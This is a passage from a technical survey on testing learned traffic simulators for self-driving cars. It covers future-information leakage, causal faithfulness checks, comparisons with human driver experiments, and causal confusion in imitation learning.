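In the version with the summary, more than a third of the total Shapley value comes from ego motion that hadn't happened yet. Removing the summary eliminates that contribution and most of the improvement in likelihood. A developer choosing by likelihood would therefore pick the version that leaks future information. Distance measures wouldn't help the developer avoid this, because the two versions score almost the same on them.

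The leaking version forecasts B more accurately against the log because the person driving the ego was responding to B. If the ego crosses the junction in the fifth second, B probably gave way in the first, so the ego's later motion indicates what B did earlier. Once a planner sets the ego's path, that motion is useless as evidence of B's behavior, but no comparison with the log can reveal this. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that a benchmark should rank only models for which the later segments of the ego's path have Shapley values below a small threshold.

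The effect is small in an average scene. Each later segment improved the forecast by about half a centimetre, with a standard deviation roughly ten times as large. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to show up mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small part of everyday traffic but are the scenes safety tests are meant to cover.

The test also misses the use of future information within a segment. With two-second segments, a model could use the ego's position at 1.8 seconds to forecast B at 0.5 seconds and still pass. Shorter segments would catch this, but the number of combinations doubles with every segment added. Tang and colleagues describe independence from the future as only a basic requirement. A model may satisfy it and still make wrong predictions when the ego takes a path people rarely drive.

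### Conditioning one step at a time

Generating the scene in small steps is a more direct way to stop agents from using future information. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera et al., 2023) describes a Waymo model that chooses a short movement for each agent twice a second. Each choice depends on every agent's earlier movements but not on any agent's current or later ones. During training, a mask hides the rest of the recording from each step. Seff and colleagues justify the half-second interval by noting that an unimpaired driver generally needs at least that long to release the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

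The researchers can condition such a model on another car's path in two ways. In temporally causal conditioning, they fix one car's movements and let the model generate the other car's movements step by step, using only the part of the fixed path already driven at each step. In acausal conditioning, they modify the model so that the whole fixed path is available from the start.

Acausal conditioning again scored better against the log. It raised soft mAP, a measure of forecasting precision, by 8.2% over forecasts made without the other car's path, while causal conditioning raised it by 3.7%. Seff and colleagues attribute acausal conditioning's higher score largely to predictions that would make no sense as reactions.

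In one scene, two cars drive in a line. When the researchers make the rear car brake to a stop, the causal version keeps the front car moving at constant speed, while the acausal version stops it too. In the logs, a rear car usually stops because the front one has, and the acausal version has learned that the two stops go together but not which one causes the other. When the researchers make the front car stop instead, both versions stop the rear car.

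In the running example the ego is in front, so, given that last result, a tester who checked only whether the follower stopped would see no difference between a leaking model and a sound one. The tester could also put the ego behind another car, make the ego brake, and check that the car in front drives on. Leakage from the follower to the car in front is also dangerous. Seff and colleagues describe an automated vehicle waiting behind a stationary car and evaluating a plan to pull away. With acausal conditioning, the model may predict that the car in front will pull away too, so a plan that would cause a rear-end collision looks safe.

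More recent planners can use the step-by-step approach with existing traffic models. *INTERACT* (2026) uses SMART's sequential structure to turn it into a forecaster that accounts for the ego's plan, without retraining. However, respecting the order of events doesn't remove hidden common causes. Seff and colleagues claim only to have avoided one source of false causal relationships, not to have identified real ones.

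### Private instructions in traffic simulators

In the forecasting models, the leaked information was the ego's path. Simulators that accept instructions can also leak the instructions. A test engineer may want car A to cut in late in front of car B, to see how the surrounding traffic responds. If the instruction reaches B, B slows before A has moved, which opens a large gap and prevents the conflict the engineer asked for.

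Current designs make it easy for agents to react to information they could not have observed. In the simulator of *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024), a single component takes in the scene and the instructions for all agents and produces a driving policy for each. *LangTraj* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) generates the joint motion of all agents from language. According to *CaFe*, agents in *LangTraj* can also use one another's planned trajectories, which the instructions have already shaped.

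CaFe's definition of causal faithfulness rules out both channels. Let cᵗ be everything observable at time t, namely the map, the signals and the motion that all agents have executed so far. Let ξ be the random draws, C the full set of instructions and Cᵢ the instruction for agent i, which is empty if the engineer gave it none. A simulator is causally faithful if, for every agent and every step,

p(xᵢ at the next step | cᵗ, ξ, C) = p(xᵢ at the next step | cᵗ, ξ, Cᵢ)

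Other agents' instructions may affect agent i only through motion that is already in cᵗ.

Simply deleting A's instruction and comparing the results wouldn't test this, because A would then drive differently and B would have good reason to respond. The test therefore uses a paired replay:

1. Run the scene with the instructions and save the motion of every instructed agent.

2. Run it again from the same start with the same random draws and no instructions, while the instructed agents repeat their saved motion.

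3. Compare the positions of the uninstructed agents in the two runs.

A causally faithful simulator must produce a difference of exactly zero. Both runs begin from the same observable state. If they agree at some step, they also agree at the next. An uninstructed agent has an empty instruction in both runs, so by the definition its next movement depends only on the observable state and the random draws, which are identical. The instructed agents repeat the same motion in both runs. By induction, the runs agree at every step.

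Unlike the deviation tests, this test needs no noise floor. All visible motion starts out the same, so if the simulator repeats exactly, any difference between runs is leakage.

### What the paired replay found

CaFe ran the test on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's data, with 32 rollouts each. It counted an uninstructed agent as affected if the agent was moving within 30 metres and ended up more than half a metre from its position in the other run.

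To isolate the effect of information, they built several designs on the same diffusion model and training data. In one, every agent receives all the instructions. In another, each agent receives only its own instruction but sees the others' planned motion. A third uses only executed motion, not any agent's plans. For an outside comparison, they added the published simulator from *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which attaches small control modules to a frozen traffic model and gives uninstructed agents an empty signal.

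| Design | Affected after 1 s | After 4 s | After 8 s | Realism score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions shared with all | 22.2% | 69.2% | 82.7% | 0.7651 | 6.06% |
| Plans shared | 0.1% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.7628 | 5.82% |
| ECoSim | 0.1% | 7.1% | 22.6% | 0.7685 | 3.49% |
| Executed motion only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7475 | 10.42% |
| CaFe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7631 | 4.81% |

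An instruction addressed to one agent can still leak to others. ECoSim's uninstructed agents receive no signal of their own, yet more than a fifth of them moved differently when other agents were instructed. The leak probably occurs in the network's later layers, where an instructed agent's altered internal features influence those of other agents.

The realism score gives no hint of any of this. The design that shares every instruction leaks most and scores slightly higher than CaFe.

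Small leaks grow over eight seconds, because an agent displaced by leakage can displace its neighbours and a slight change in probabilities can change a random draw. These percentages therefore don't count how many drivers braked too soon. A second test measured premature reactions more directly. The researchers gave only A an instruction, let every agent drive freely, and recorded whose motion first differed from a run without the instruction. B's motion changed before A's in 2.6% of rollouts with shared plans and in none with CaFe. Premature reactions seem much rarer than the displacement figures might suggest, although the two tests use different scenes.

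### How CaFe keeps the plans apart

Once a second, CaFe makes two passes over the scene. A private pass plans each agent's motion using that agent's own instruction. A public pass, which uses no language, forecasts every agent's motion from the motion it has already executed. When an agent's private plan accounts for other vehicles, it uses only their public forecasts, not their private plans. As A begins to drift across the lane, its public forecast changes, and B can respond.

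The public forecasts help agents avoid collisions. The design that uses only executed motion is equally free of leakage, but its agents collide more than twice as often as CaFe's. In replays of 500 selected interactions, B hit A in 9.8% of rollouts under that design and in 5.8% under CaFe.

The wording of an instruction can also give an agent information it could not have observed. From "slow down for the car that is about to cut in", B learns what A will do, however well the network separates the agents. CaFe therefore uses new instructions that each describe only the vehicle they are for. To find out which manoeuvres were reactions, it uses what it calls a ghost test. When a car slows, a simulated copy of it continues without slowing. The first road user in the copy's way counts as the cause, provided that road user would have reached the point of conflict first. If the copy reaches a red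 light before it meets anyone, the signal counts as the cause.

Keeping the instructions private barely changed how often agents followed them. CaFe's agents carried out 40.8% of their timed instructions, compared with 40.9% when the agents shared their plans. But the same model performed 38.0% of the manoeuvres without any language, so the instructions had only a modest effect. Stronger instructions would be a harder test of whether agents can be controlled while their instructions stay private.

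*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts information with explicit rules instead. Its method generates both an attacking vehicle and the ego's response. Each rule specifies which vehicle it may move and which vehicles it may take into account, and the ego's rules may refer to the attacker only from the moment the attack begins. The method first computes the attack against an ego that hasn't reacted, then holds the attack fixed while it computes the response. In one cut-in, the ego keeps to its original motion until its release time and then brakes at 2.8 m/s². Without the separation of roles, the ego's safety rules moved the attacker out of the way and cancelled the attack. Someone must define when an attack starts, which is easier for a cut-in than for a car that hesitates.

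### Applying the test to the ego vehicle

The paired replay concerns instructions, but a tester can use the same idea for the ego's path. The tester runs two ego trajectories with matched random draws. The trajectories are identical for three seconds, after which one holds 10 m/s and the other brakes at 4 m/s². The follower's motion must be the same in both runs for those three seconds, because nothing it could have observed differs. If the follower is already 0.3 m/s slower at the three-second mark in the braking run, the model is leaking information about the ego's future. A response within half a second after braking starts isn't leakage, but it would be faster than Seff and colleagues consider normal for a human driver.

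A simulator that receives the planner's movements one step at a time should pass this test automatically, since the later movements don't exist yet. The test is more useful when the tester supplies a complete ego path in advance, as in any experiment with scripted deviations.

### What a pass leaves open

An agent that ignores everyone shows no leakage, so log replay would score a perfect zero on the paired replay. A tester therefore also needs the deviation test to establish that the agents respond at all.

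CaFe's result of zero applies only to instructions. Its definition allows agents to coordinate through shared random draws. When no agent has an instruction, the private and public plans are the same, so B's movements can depend on what A is going to do, as they could in the original diffusion model. If chance leads A to plan a cut-in, B could in principle make room before A moves, and the paired replay would not detect it. The researchers tested only language instructions, not goal points or sketched routes.

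Removing leakage also does not improve the response itself. In the 500 replayed interactions, B slowed at about the right time in 81.7% of CaFe's rollouts and hit A in 5.8%. The underlying model without language has the same figures, because an uninstructed agent in CaFe drives exactly as it would in that model. It is unknown whether human drivers would have hit A less often, because A's generated motion differs from the recording and no one has driven behind a vehicle moving that way.

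## Deciding which response counts as correct

A simulated follower may react clearly to the ego vehicle's early braking, without any leakage, and still react wrongly. The log contains no human response to that braking, so researchers have looked for a standard in safety rules, experiments on people, comparable scenes in the logs, other simulators and models of human reaction time.

### Safety and feasibility rules

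Rules are the easiest standard to apply because they need no data on how people respond. A tester can count collisions, as ReactSim-Bench does, and can reject a simulated follower that brakes harder than any tyre allows. Johnson, Engström and Victor describe a more elaborate rule in *The Field of Safe Motion*. Their model determines whether a driver has a collision-free escape route at a given moment, considering what the driver can physically do and what others might foreseeably do. It can identify conflicts that leave a driver no safe option, but not how often people take an escape route when there is one.

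An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose people yield to a particular cut-in 70% of the time, and 10% of those who don't yield hit the ego vehicle. The last column gives the negative log probability of what people did under each model, which is the loss traffic models are trained to minimize.

| Model of the driver behind | Yields | Collisions per 1,000 cut-ins | Average loss against human responses |
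|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 70% | 30 | 0.61 |
| Almost always yields | 99% | 1 | 1.39 |
| Always yields | 100% | 0 | Infinite |

Ranking the models by how few collisions they have puts the faithful model last, and would do so even if people yielded only 10% of the time. Ranking them by how closely they match people's behavior reverses the order. A tester could require some collisions, but would need data on people to know that 30 is the right number, because neither physics nor traffic law determines it.

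### Human responses to imposed manoeuvres

In at least one experiment, most people failed to avoid a collision that was physically avoidable. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put 64 British drivers in a simulator at 40 mph (about 65 km/h). After about 13 uneventful minutes, an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane along a fixed path, 5.15 seconds before the two would collide if the participant did nothing.

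The oncoming car's path had three variants. In the steep variant, the car crossed the lane and left room on the side nearest the centre of the road, and 19 of 21 drivers escaped through that gap. In the shallow variant, it stayed near the centre line, and 20 of 21 drivers passed it on the shoulder side. In the medium variant, it headed straight for the driver, and 19 of 22 drivers crashed. The three who escaped steered towards the centre without braking.

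A traffic model that always avoided the oncoming car would pass any safety rule, but it would wrongly predict what most drivers did in the medium variant. It would be wrong to call those drivers incompetent. Johnson and colleagues point out that steering towards the centre worked only because the oncoming car kept going. If it had turned back into its own lane, the three drivers who avoided it would probably have crashed, and several of the others would have escaped.

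They checked this explanation by computing which positions each car could reach over the next four seconds, then removing the participant's positions that the oncoming car could also reach. In their example from the medium variant, the participant had no guaranteed safe position left once the oncoming car entered the lane, and never regained one. The calculation depends on what the driver believes the other car might do. For instance, it assumes that the oncoming car won't swerve further towards the shoulder.

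Nearly all drivers in the experiment released the accelerator in all three variants, so a tester who recorded only that would see no difference between the variants. Johnson and colleagues counted braking from the point where the pedal was 15% down, which slows the car at about 1 m/s², and steering from a wheel angle of five degrees. They ignored anything in the first 0.4 seconds as too early to be a response. A tester comparing a traffic model with these drivers should apply equivalent thresholds to the simulated car.

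Each participant faced only one conflict, because people who have just had a near miss start to expect another. In an earlier experiment by Weber and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues review, participants faced eight conflicts and crashed markedly more often in the first than in the rest. They drove a real car around a closed test track while a headset showed them virtual traffic, which let them feel the car move without endangering anyone.

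Johnson and colleagues used a fixed simulator at the lower end of the quality range, and their participants knew that a crash couldn't hurt them. The researchers expect such experiments to get the differences between variants roughly right, even if the absolute behaviour is inaccurate. The results are therefore good grounds for rejecting a traffic model that crashes equally often in all three variants, but weaker grounds for requiring a crash rate of exactly 86% in the medium variant.

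#### When both drivers can respond

The oncoming car in that study followed a script. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) instead had two people drive towards a point where their lanes merged. Each saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only their own car's speed. Neither had right of way. The researchers chose starting positions and speeds so that the cars would collide if neither driver changed speed.

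Nine pairs of drivers each drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision. When neither driver had an advantage, the driver on the right went first in a small majority of trials. In five of the ten conditions where one driver had an advantage, the same side went first every time.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a regression to these outcomes, using as its main input a car's projected lead, which is the lead it would have at the merge point if both cars held their speed. Each extra metre of projected lead multiplied the odds of going first by about 3.2. For the same projected lead, being 0.8 m/s faster divided the odds by about 15. They explain that the faster car usually started further back, so the slower one was ahead when the drivers took control.

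A tester could start a traffic model from the same 11 states and compare who goes first with the human results. The researchers set those states, so the drivers' choices can't have produced them, as they can in a log. But from then on each driver reacts to the other, so the results describe how the pair behaves and don't isolate how one driver responds to a fixed manoeuvre. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), which fits a model to the same data, gives the participants' instruction as "Maintain your initial velocity yet prevent a collision." That is an unusual task, and drivers in ordinary traffic, such as people late for work, may weigh the two aims differently.

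*Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023) uses a design closer to a planner test. A programmed car tries to merge in front of the participant in congested traffic, and the researchers vary where it starts to negotiate, how hard it slows and how soon its lane ends. If the participant leaves no room, the car slows down and merges behind. The intervention is therefore a way of driving that adapts to the participant, as a real planner would. However, participants are asked to judge the merging car, and such judgements, like people's ratings of generated video, don't measure how they would drive.

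Drivers would respond most naturally on public roads, but researchers can't ethically cut in dangerously on a stranger. A test vehicle could instead randomly vary harmless choices, such as easing off the accelerator half a second earlier on some approaches. Other drivers' responses would provide a sound standard for mild deviations but little evidence about emergencies.

### Matched comparisons within the logs

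Logs contain a few natural deviations, such as a driver who brakes at a green light for no visible reason. A tester can compare the behavior of the cars behind those drivers with that of cars in similar scenes where the driver in front kept going.

The comparison needs the back-door adjustment described earlier because deviations are more common in some situations than in others. In an invented example, followers at short gaps brake hard 60% of the time after an unexpected braking and 10% of the time otherwise. At long gaps, the rates are 20% and 5%. If 80% of the unexpected brakings but only 30% of the ordinary approaches happened at short gaps, the raw rates are 52% and 6.5%, a difference of 45.5 percentage points. The difference is 50 points within the short-gap group and 15 points within the long-gap group. If the planned test has equal numbers of short and long gaps, the correct figure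 is the average of these, 32.5 points. The raw comparison overstates the effect by 13 points because it mixes the effect of braking with the effect of a short gap.

Matching can't remove the effect of a hidden common cause. A partial check is to compare the followers with their matched counterparts in the second before the unexpected braking. If the followers were already slowing more, something else probably influenced both them and the drivers who braked.

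*Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of two American highways, US101 and I80, to test whether prediction models with a low position error also reproduced recognisable human behaviour. Each of three models received three seconds of a vehicle's motion and predicted the next five, while the surrounding vehicles kept to their recorded paths.

One model, CSP-LSTM, is a neural network that takes in the motion of neighbouring vehicles. Another, IPBT, combines candidate paths and revises them when it predicts a collision. The third, BIP-KM, uses a driver's own motion to infer where that driver is heading and ignores all other traffic. After five seconds, the position errors were 4.5 metres for CSP-LSTM, 5.6 metres for IPBT and 6.2 metres for BIP-KM.

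Matching the order in which vehicles merge is not evidence that a model reacts to the other vehicle, because if both cars carry on as they were, the one ahead usually arrives first. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead always passed the merging point first. All three models matched the whole pattern of who goes first with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, even though BIP-KM had no information about the other vehicle.

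The models did worse on courtesy lane changes, in which a driver on the highway moves over to make room for someone joining. Srinivasan and colleagues compared merges where the two vehicles were due to arrive within a second of each other with other merges. When they looked five seconds before the merge on US101, they found that drivers changed lanes at significantly different rates in the two groups (p = 0.0367). None of the models showed a significant difference, and CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest position error, predicted the fewest lane changes on both US101 and I80. The models also had trouble with lane changes to pass a slower vehicle. On I80, where traffic was heavier, none reproduced the pattern beyond a one-second window.

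The low number of lane changes predicted by CSP-LSTM is stronger evidence than the significance test. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five time windows on each of two highways. If there were no real effect and the ten tests were independent, there would be about a 31% chance of at least one p-value as low as the one they reported. A nonsignificant result for a model doesn't prove that it differs from people either, since the test has little power to detect an effect when the model predicts few lane changes. Srinivasan and colleagues also grouped scenes by arrival time alone, so heavier traffic could have affected both the conflicts and the lane changes.

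The study still makes a good case against judging a model by average position error, but it tested predictions of recorded scenes and never made a vehicle depart from the log.

### Simulators that try several actions from one moment

A simulator can show the outcomes of several actions from nearly the same starting point, which no log can. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) uses this approach to build a dataset in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. An expert program first drives a route with access to information that a real car wouldn't have. The researchers then pick the moment just before the expert makes a safety-relevant manoeuvre, and rerun the route for each of 12 alternatives. In each rerun, the ego vehicle accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right, at one of three strengths, for 2.5 seconds before the expert takes over again.

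Each moment has 13 futures, including the expert's own drive. The final dataset has 606 groups of 13, or 7,878 trajectories. The researchers started with 2,467 groups and discarded most of them, often because the ego vehicle hadn't carried out the intended action exactly.

Khanzada and colleagues rerun each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved state, so the other vehicles may not be in quite the same positions when the action starts. In the held-out test data, 94.6% of the pairs they checked matched closely enough. They call the results matched rollouts and say that these don't establish exact causal effects.

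Even with exact restarts, BranchDrive's futures would show how CARLA's own programs drive the surrounding traffic, so a traffic model that matched them perfectly would have learned to respond like those programs. The dataset's scored outcomes also mainly describe the ego vehicle, such as its acceleration and how far it travelled. They include its distance from other road users, but not when or how strongly those road users respond.

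Data like these could help test a training method. A developer could record passive traffic in CARLA, train a traffic model on the recordings, and check its responses against what CARLA's vehicles do when the ego vehicle deviates. The developer could also hide a hazard from the recordings. If the method can't recover the right response when that response is known, there is little reason to trust it on data from human drivers. Success would be more limited evidence that the method works on such data, because people behave less regularly than CARLA's programs.

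### Models of reaction time and surprise

Experiments cover few scenes, and a model of human reactions could extend their results to others. The simplest such model, a single reaction time for every driver, works badly because response times vary with the situation. Johnson and colleagues measured typical response times of 3.5 to 4 seconds, compared with about one second in earlier experiments where a car suddenly pulled out at a junction. They attribute the difference largely to how gradually the conflict in their experiment developed. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar pattern of stimulus, wait and response, in which the driver's timing depends on the time available, the possible ways out and uncertainty about how the conflict will develop. A tester who expected a response within a second would wrongly reject an accurate model of these drivers.

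It is often unclear when to start timing a driver's response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a proposal by Engström and colleagues to start at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver then accumulates such evidence until there is enough to act on. On this view, brake lights ahead can start the timing at a green light but not at a red one, where the driver behind expects them and may already be slowing. If the tester uses a learned traffic model to decide what a driver would have expected, any errors in that model carry over into the standard for a correct response.

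*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a complete simulated driver. The simulated driver estimates distance and closing speed from the other car's apparent size and how fast that size grows, and it can't detect growth below a threshold. It predicts several possible futures for the other car, favouring those in which the car obeys the rules. At each step it measures how badly its current plan fits those futures and adds the result to a running total. It makes a new plan once the total crosses a limit. It considers only a limited number of plans, and it takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals.

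In one run, the simulated driver was following a car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds when that car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. With a longer gap, the car ahead appears to grow more slowly, so the simulated driver responds later, as people do.

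Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human data on braking cars and on the three oncoming-car variants. They then applied the unchanged model to a Canadian simulator experiment in which another car turned into the participant's lane without giving way. They used only the first response of each of 26 people per variant and ran the model 96 times. The median reaction times of the model and the participants were generally within 0.2 seconds of each other.

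They also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Without the gradual accumulation of evidence, the model reacted sooner and avoided every collision in the harder variant of the Canadian experiment, where people often crashed. When the full model could consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate in the medium oncoming-car variant fell from 82.3% to 51.6%, compared with 86.4% for people. In both tests, the model crashed less but matched people less closely, as with the invented model that always yields. In the shallow oncoming-car variant, however, where 20 of 21 people avoided a collision, the model without gradual accumulation usually crashed because it braked to a stop and could then no longer steer aside.

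The full model has gaps that matter for a traffic simulator. It uses one set of parameters for everyone, so its reaction times vary less than people's. It also doesn't represent distraction, which may be why about a tenth of the participants in the harder Canadian variant crashed without any visible reaction. The tests involved only one other vehicle, which never reacted in return.

In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) represent the variation between drivers directly. Their employer, the self-driving company Nuro, uses the method to estimate how dangerous a simulated conflict would have been. The method finds the moment when a driver could first have noticed the conflict, simulates a range of reaction times from there, and weights each outcome by its probability. It might give one conflict a 20% chance of injury, a 30% chance of property damage and a 50% chance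 of no collision.

On more than 300 reconstructed crashes and near misses, the predicted number of collisions was within 1% of the actual number. This supports using the method to predict totals, but it doesn't show that individual responses are right, because errors can cancel out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people yield to 90% of wide cut-ins and 50% of tight ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that yields to 70% of both produces the right total number of yields but makes tight cut-ins look safer than they are.

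### Comparing responses, and how many trials it takes

Once a tester has data on human responses to a manoeuvre, they should simulate the same manoeuvre from the same starting state in the traffic model. They should compare the simulated and human drivers on at least the share who yield, when they begin to respond and how hard they brake. Comparing whole distributions is better than comparing averages, which can hide important differences.

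For shares, Schumann and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the human distribution over outcomes, q the model's and m the average of the two, then

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For the invented cut-in, the model that always yields scores 0.17 and the faithful one 0.

They compare response times using the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, it is calculated by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between corresponding values. Suppose four people respond after 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.2 seconds, and four simulated drivers after 1.3, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5 seconds. Both groups average 1.4 seconds, but the distance between them is 0.35 seconds, half of which comes from the one slow person the model fails to reproduce. Drivers who never respond have no response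 time, and leaving them out would make the group look more alert than it was, so the tester should report their share separately.

People brake harder when the situation is more urgent, so a follower that starts braking late will also brake harder. To find out whether the braking force itself is wrong, the tester should compare the follower with human drivers who had the same gap and closing speed when they began to brake.

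The number of human trials usually limits what such a comparison can establish, since simulated ones cost little. If people yield with probability p and the model's share is known almost exactly, the number of drivers needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p)/Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 0.7, a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 41 drivers, 10 points about 165 and 5 points about 660. For response times, the variance replaces p(1 − p). With a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, detecting a shift of 0.2 seconds takes about 49 drivers.

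By this measure, the experiments above can detect only large errors. When 19 of 22 drivers crash, the 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate runs from about 65% to 97%. That is enough to reject the version of Schumann and colleagues' model that considered ten times as many plans and crashed 51.6% of the time, but not to choose between a model that crashes 70% of the time and one that crashes 95% of the time.

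Repeated trials by the same people provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If each pair of drivers completes k trials and the correlation between results from the same pair is ρ, the effective number of independent trials is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Siebinga and colleagues had 90 trials per condition, ten from each pair. If ρ were 0.2, those would be equivalent to about 32 independent trials. Their regression allows for differences between pairs by giving each pair its own baseline. Khanzada and colleagues likewise treat BranchDrive as 606 cases instead of 7,878.

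Observing rare responses requires the largest samples. If one driver in fifty reacts dangerously late, an experiment needs 149 drivers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That is more than twice as many as Johnson and colleagues tested across all three variants.

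## Finding the cause of a wrong response and correcting it

Comparing a traffic model with human drivers may show that the simulated follower brakes too late when the ego vehicle brakes early. The comparison doesn't show what to change, because the error could have several causes that need different fixes. The model may rely on the wrong cue, the logs may contain too few similar situations, or the recorded drivers may have reacted to something the logs left out.

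### A diagnostic order

The developer should first rule out faults in the test, such as unmatched random draws or a conflict that no driver could avoid. If the follower brakes too early, future leakage is the first cause to suspect, and separating the agents' private plans, as *CaFe* does, can remove it. The remaining causes follow, starting with those that take the least effort to test.

| Suspected cause | Typical pattern | Experiment that isolates it | Repair |
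|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Responses get worse later in the rollout | Put the other road users back in their recorded states just before the ego deviates | Closed-loop training |
| Causal confusion | The model fits the logs well but follows an irrelevant cue | Change one cue and hold everything else fixed | Hide or randomise the cue, or collect cases that separate it from the real cause |
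| Missing support | Failures cluster in situations that are rare in the logs | Compare equally difficult cases that are common and rare in the logs | More varied data, self-play or a structured driver model |
| Hidden common cause | Responses are wrong even in common situations and with sensible cues | Impose the ego's braking on real drivers | Record the missing cause, or train on imposed braking |

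The first three experiments need only the model and the logs. The fourth needs new data from people, because a model can reproduce the logs perfectly and still have this fault. A model may have several faults, so the developer should repeat the original test after each repair.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This fits the recordings well, because the light is on for almost all of the time the driver is braking. On the road, the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is still off. The network drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

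To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations for each of two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, this information was a small symbol on the screen. All the networks reached nearly zero error on demonstrations they had not seen, but those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra information had lower prediction error but scored worse in play.

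They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by other researchers in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and needed 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other network.

Their remedy has two stages. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they train one network to work with any of them:

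action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that shows which inputs the network may use. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item, which sets the disallowed inputs to zero. Training uses a new random G each time. In the second stage, the researchers test different versions of G, either by letting the network act and recording its reward or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the versions lead to different actions.

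On both control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of trial runs. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate facts about the scene, and performance fell when De Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs. They validated the remedy only in these simple settings.

A traffic model lacks a suitable reward for the second stage. If the developer rewarded the absence of collisions, the search would favour the cues that prevent the most crashes, which may not be the cues people use. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for rewards or questions to an expert by choosing the system's starting state, but a developer cannot do this with passively recorded logs.

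Researchers still test repairs by adding false cues. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) adds icons to camera images from the CARLA simulator. The icons indicate the expert's action but don't change how the car or the expert behaves. Someone developing a traffic model could likewise add a meaningless cue to the training data and check whether a proposed repair makes the model ignore it.

### The copycat problem

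In a common form of causal confusion, a model repeats its own last action. Suppose a recorded follower holds its speed for four seconds and then brakes for four. At ten steps per second, a model that always repeats the previous action is right on 79 of 80 steps, but it would never start to brake by itself.

The same fault can be hard to notice in a model that produces probabilities, because its followers' behaviour can vary plausibly between rollouts. From this recording, the model could learn that a follower holding its speed starts to brake at one step in 40, regardless of what the ego does. Its followers would then brake after four seconds on average, and only 22% would start to brake within a second of the ego doing so.

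In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) detect the problem by measuring how well a small network can predict the next action from the previous nine. On all six simulated robot tasks they tested, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. On a humanoid robot task, the prediction error for the imitator was about one thirty-eighth of the error for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move. A traffic developer could run the same comparison between recorded and simulated followers.

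To isolate the fault, the developer can give the follower two histories that end in the same state. In one, it has held 10 m/s for the past second, and in the other it has slowed to 10 m/s from 11. If the ego brakes the same way in both cases but the follower responds only in the second, the model is relying too heavily on the follower's past motion.

Wen and colleagues' repair trains a second network to recover the previous action a₍ₜ₋₁₎ from the first network's internal summary eₜ. The first network learns to make this difficult by maximising

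H(a₍ₜ₋₁₎ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action when the second network knows both the summary and the correct next action aₜ. Including aₜ protects information about the past that also helps to predict what comes next. The method improved performance across their robot tasks, but they didn't test it on traffic.

A simpler fix is to withhold the history from the model. The model then loses useful information, because a following vehicle's earlier slow reactions are evidence that its driver is distracted.

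Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributes them to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. The two experiments in the table can help separate these explanations. If a follower responds correctly after the tester restores its recorded state, drift caused the failure. If changing an irrelevant cue alters the follower's response even in a recorded state, reliance on that cue caused it. The paper adds that none of the specialised repairs has been shown to work on a different instance of the problem.

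### Removing vehicles that shouldn't matter

A traffic model can also rely on road users that have no influence on the driver it imitates. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with human labels for Waymo's validation scenes. In each scene, five people marked every road user that affected the driver of the recording vehicle. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant.

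The researchers then deleted all road users that had not influenced the recording vehicle's driver, and used forecasting models to predict the vehicle's path. A perfect model would make the same forecast with or without them.

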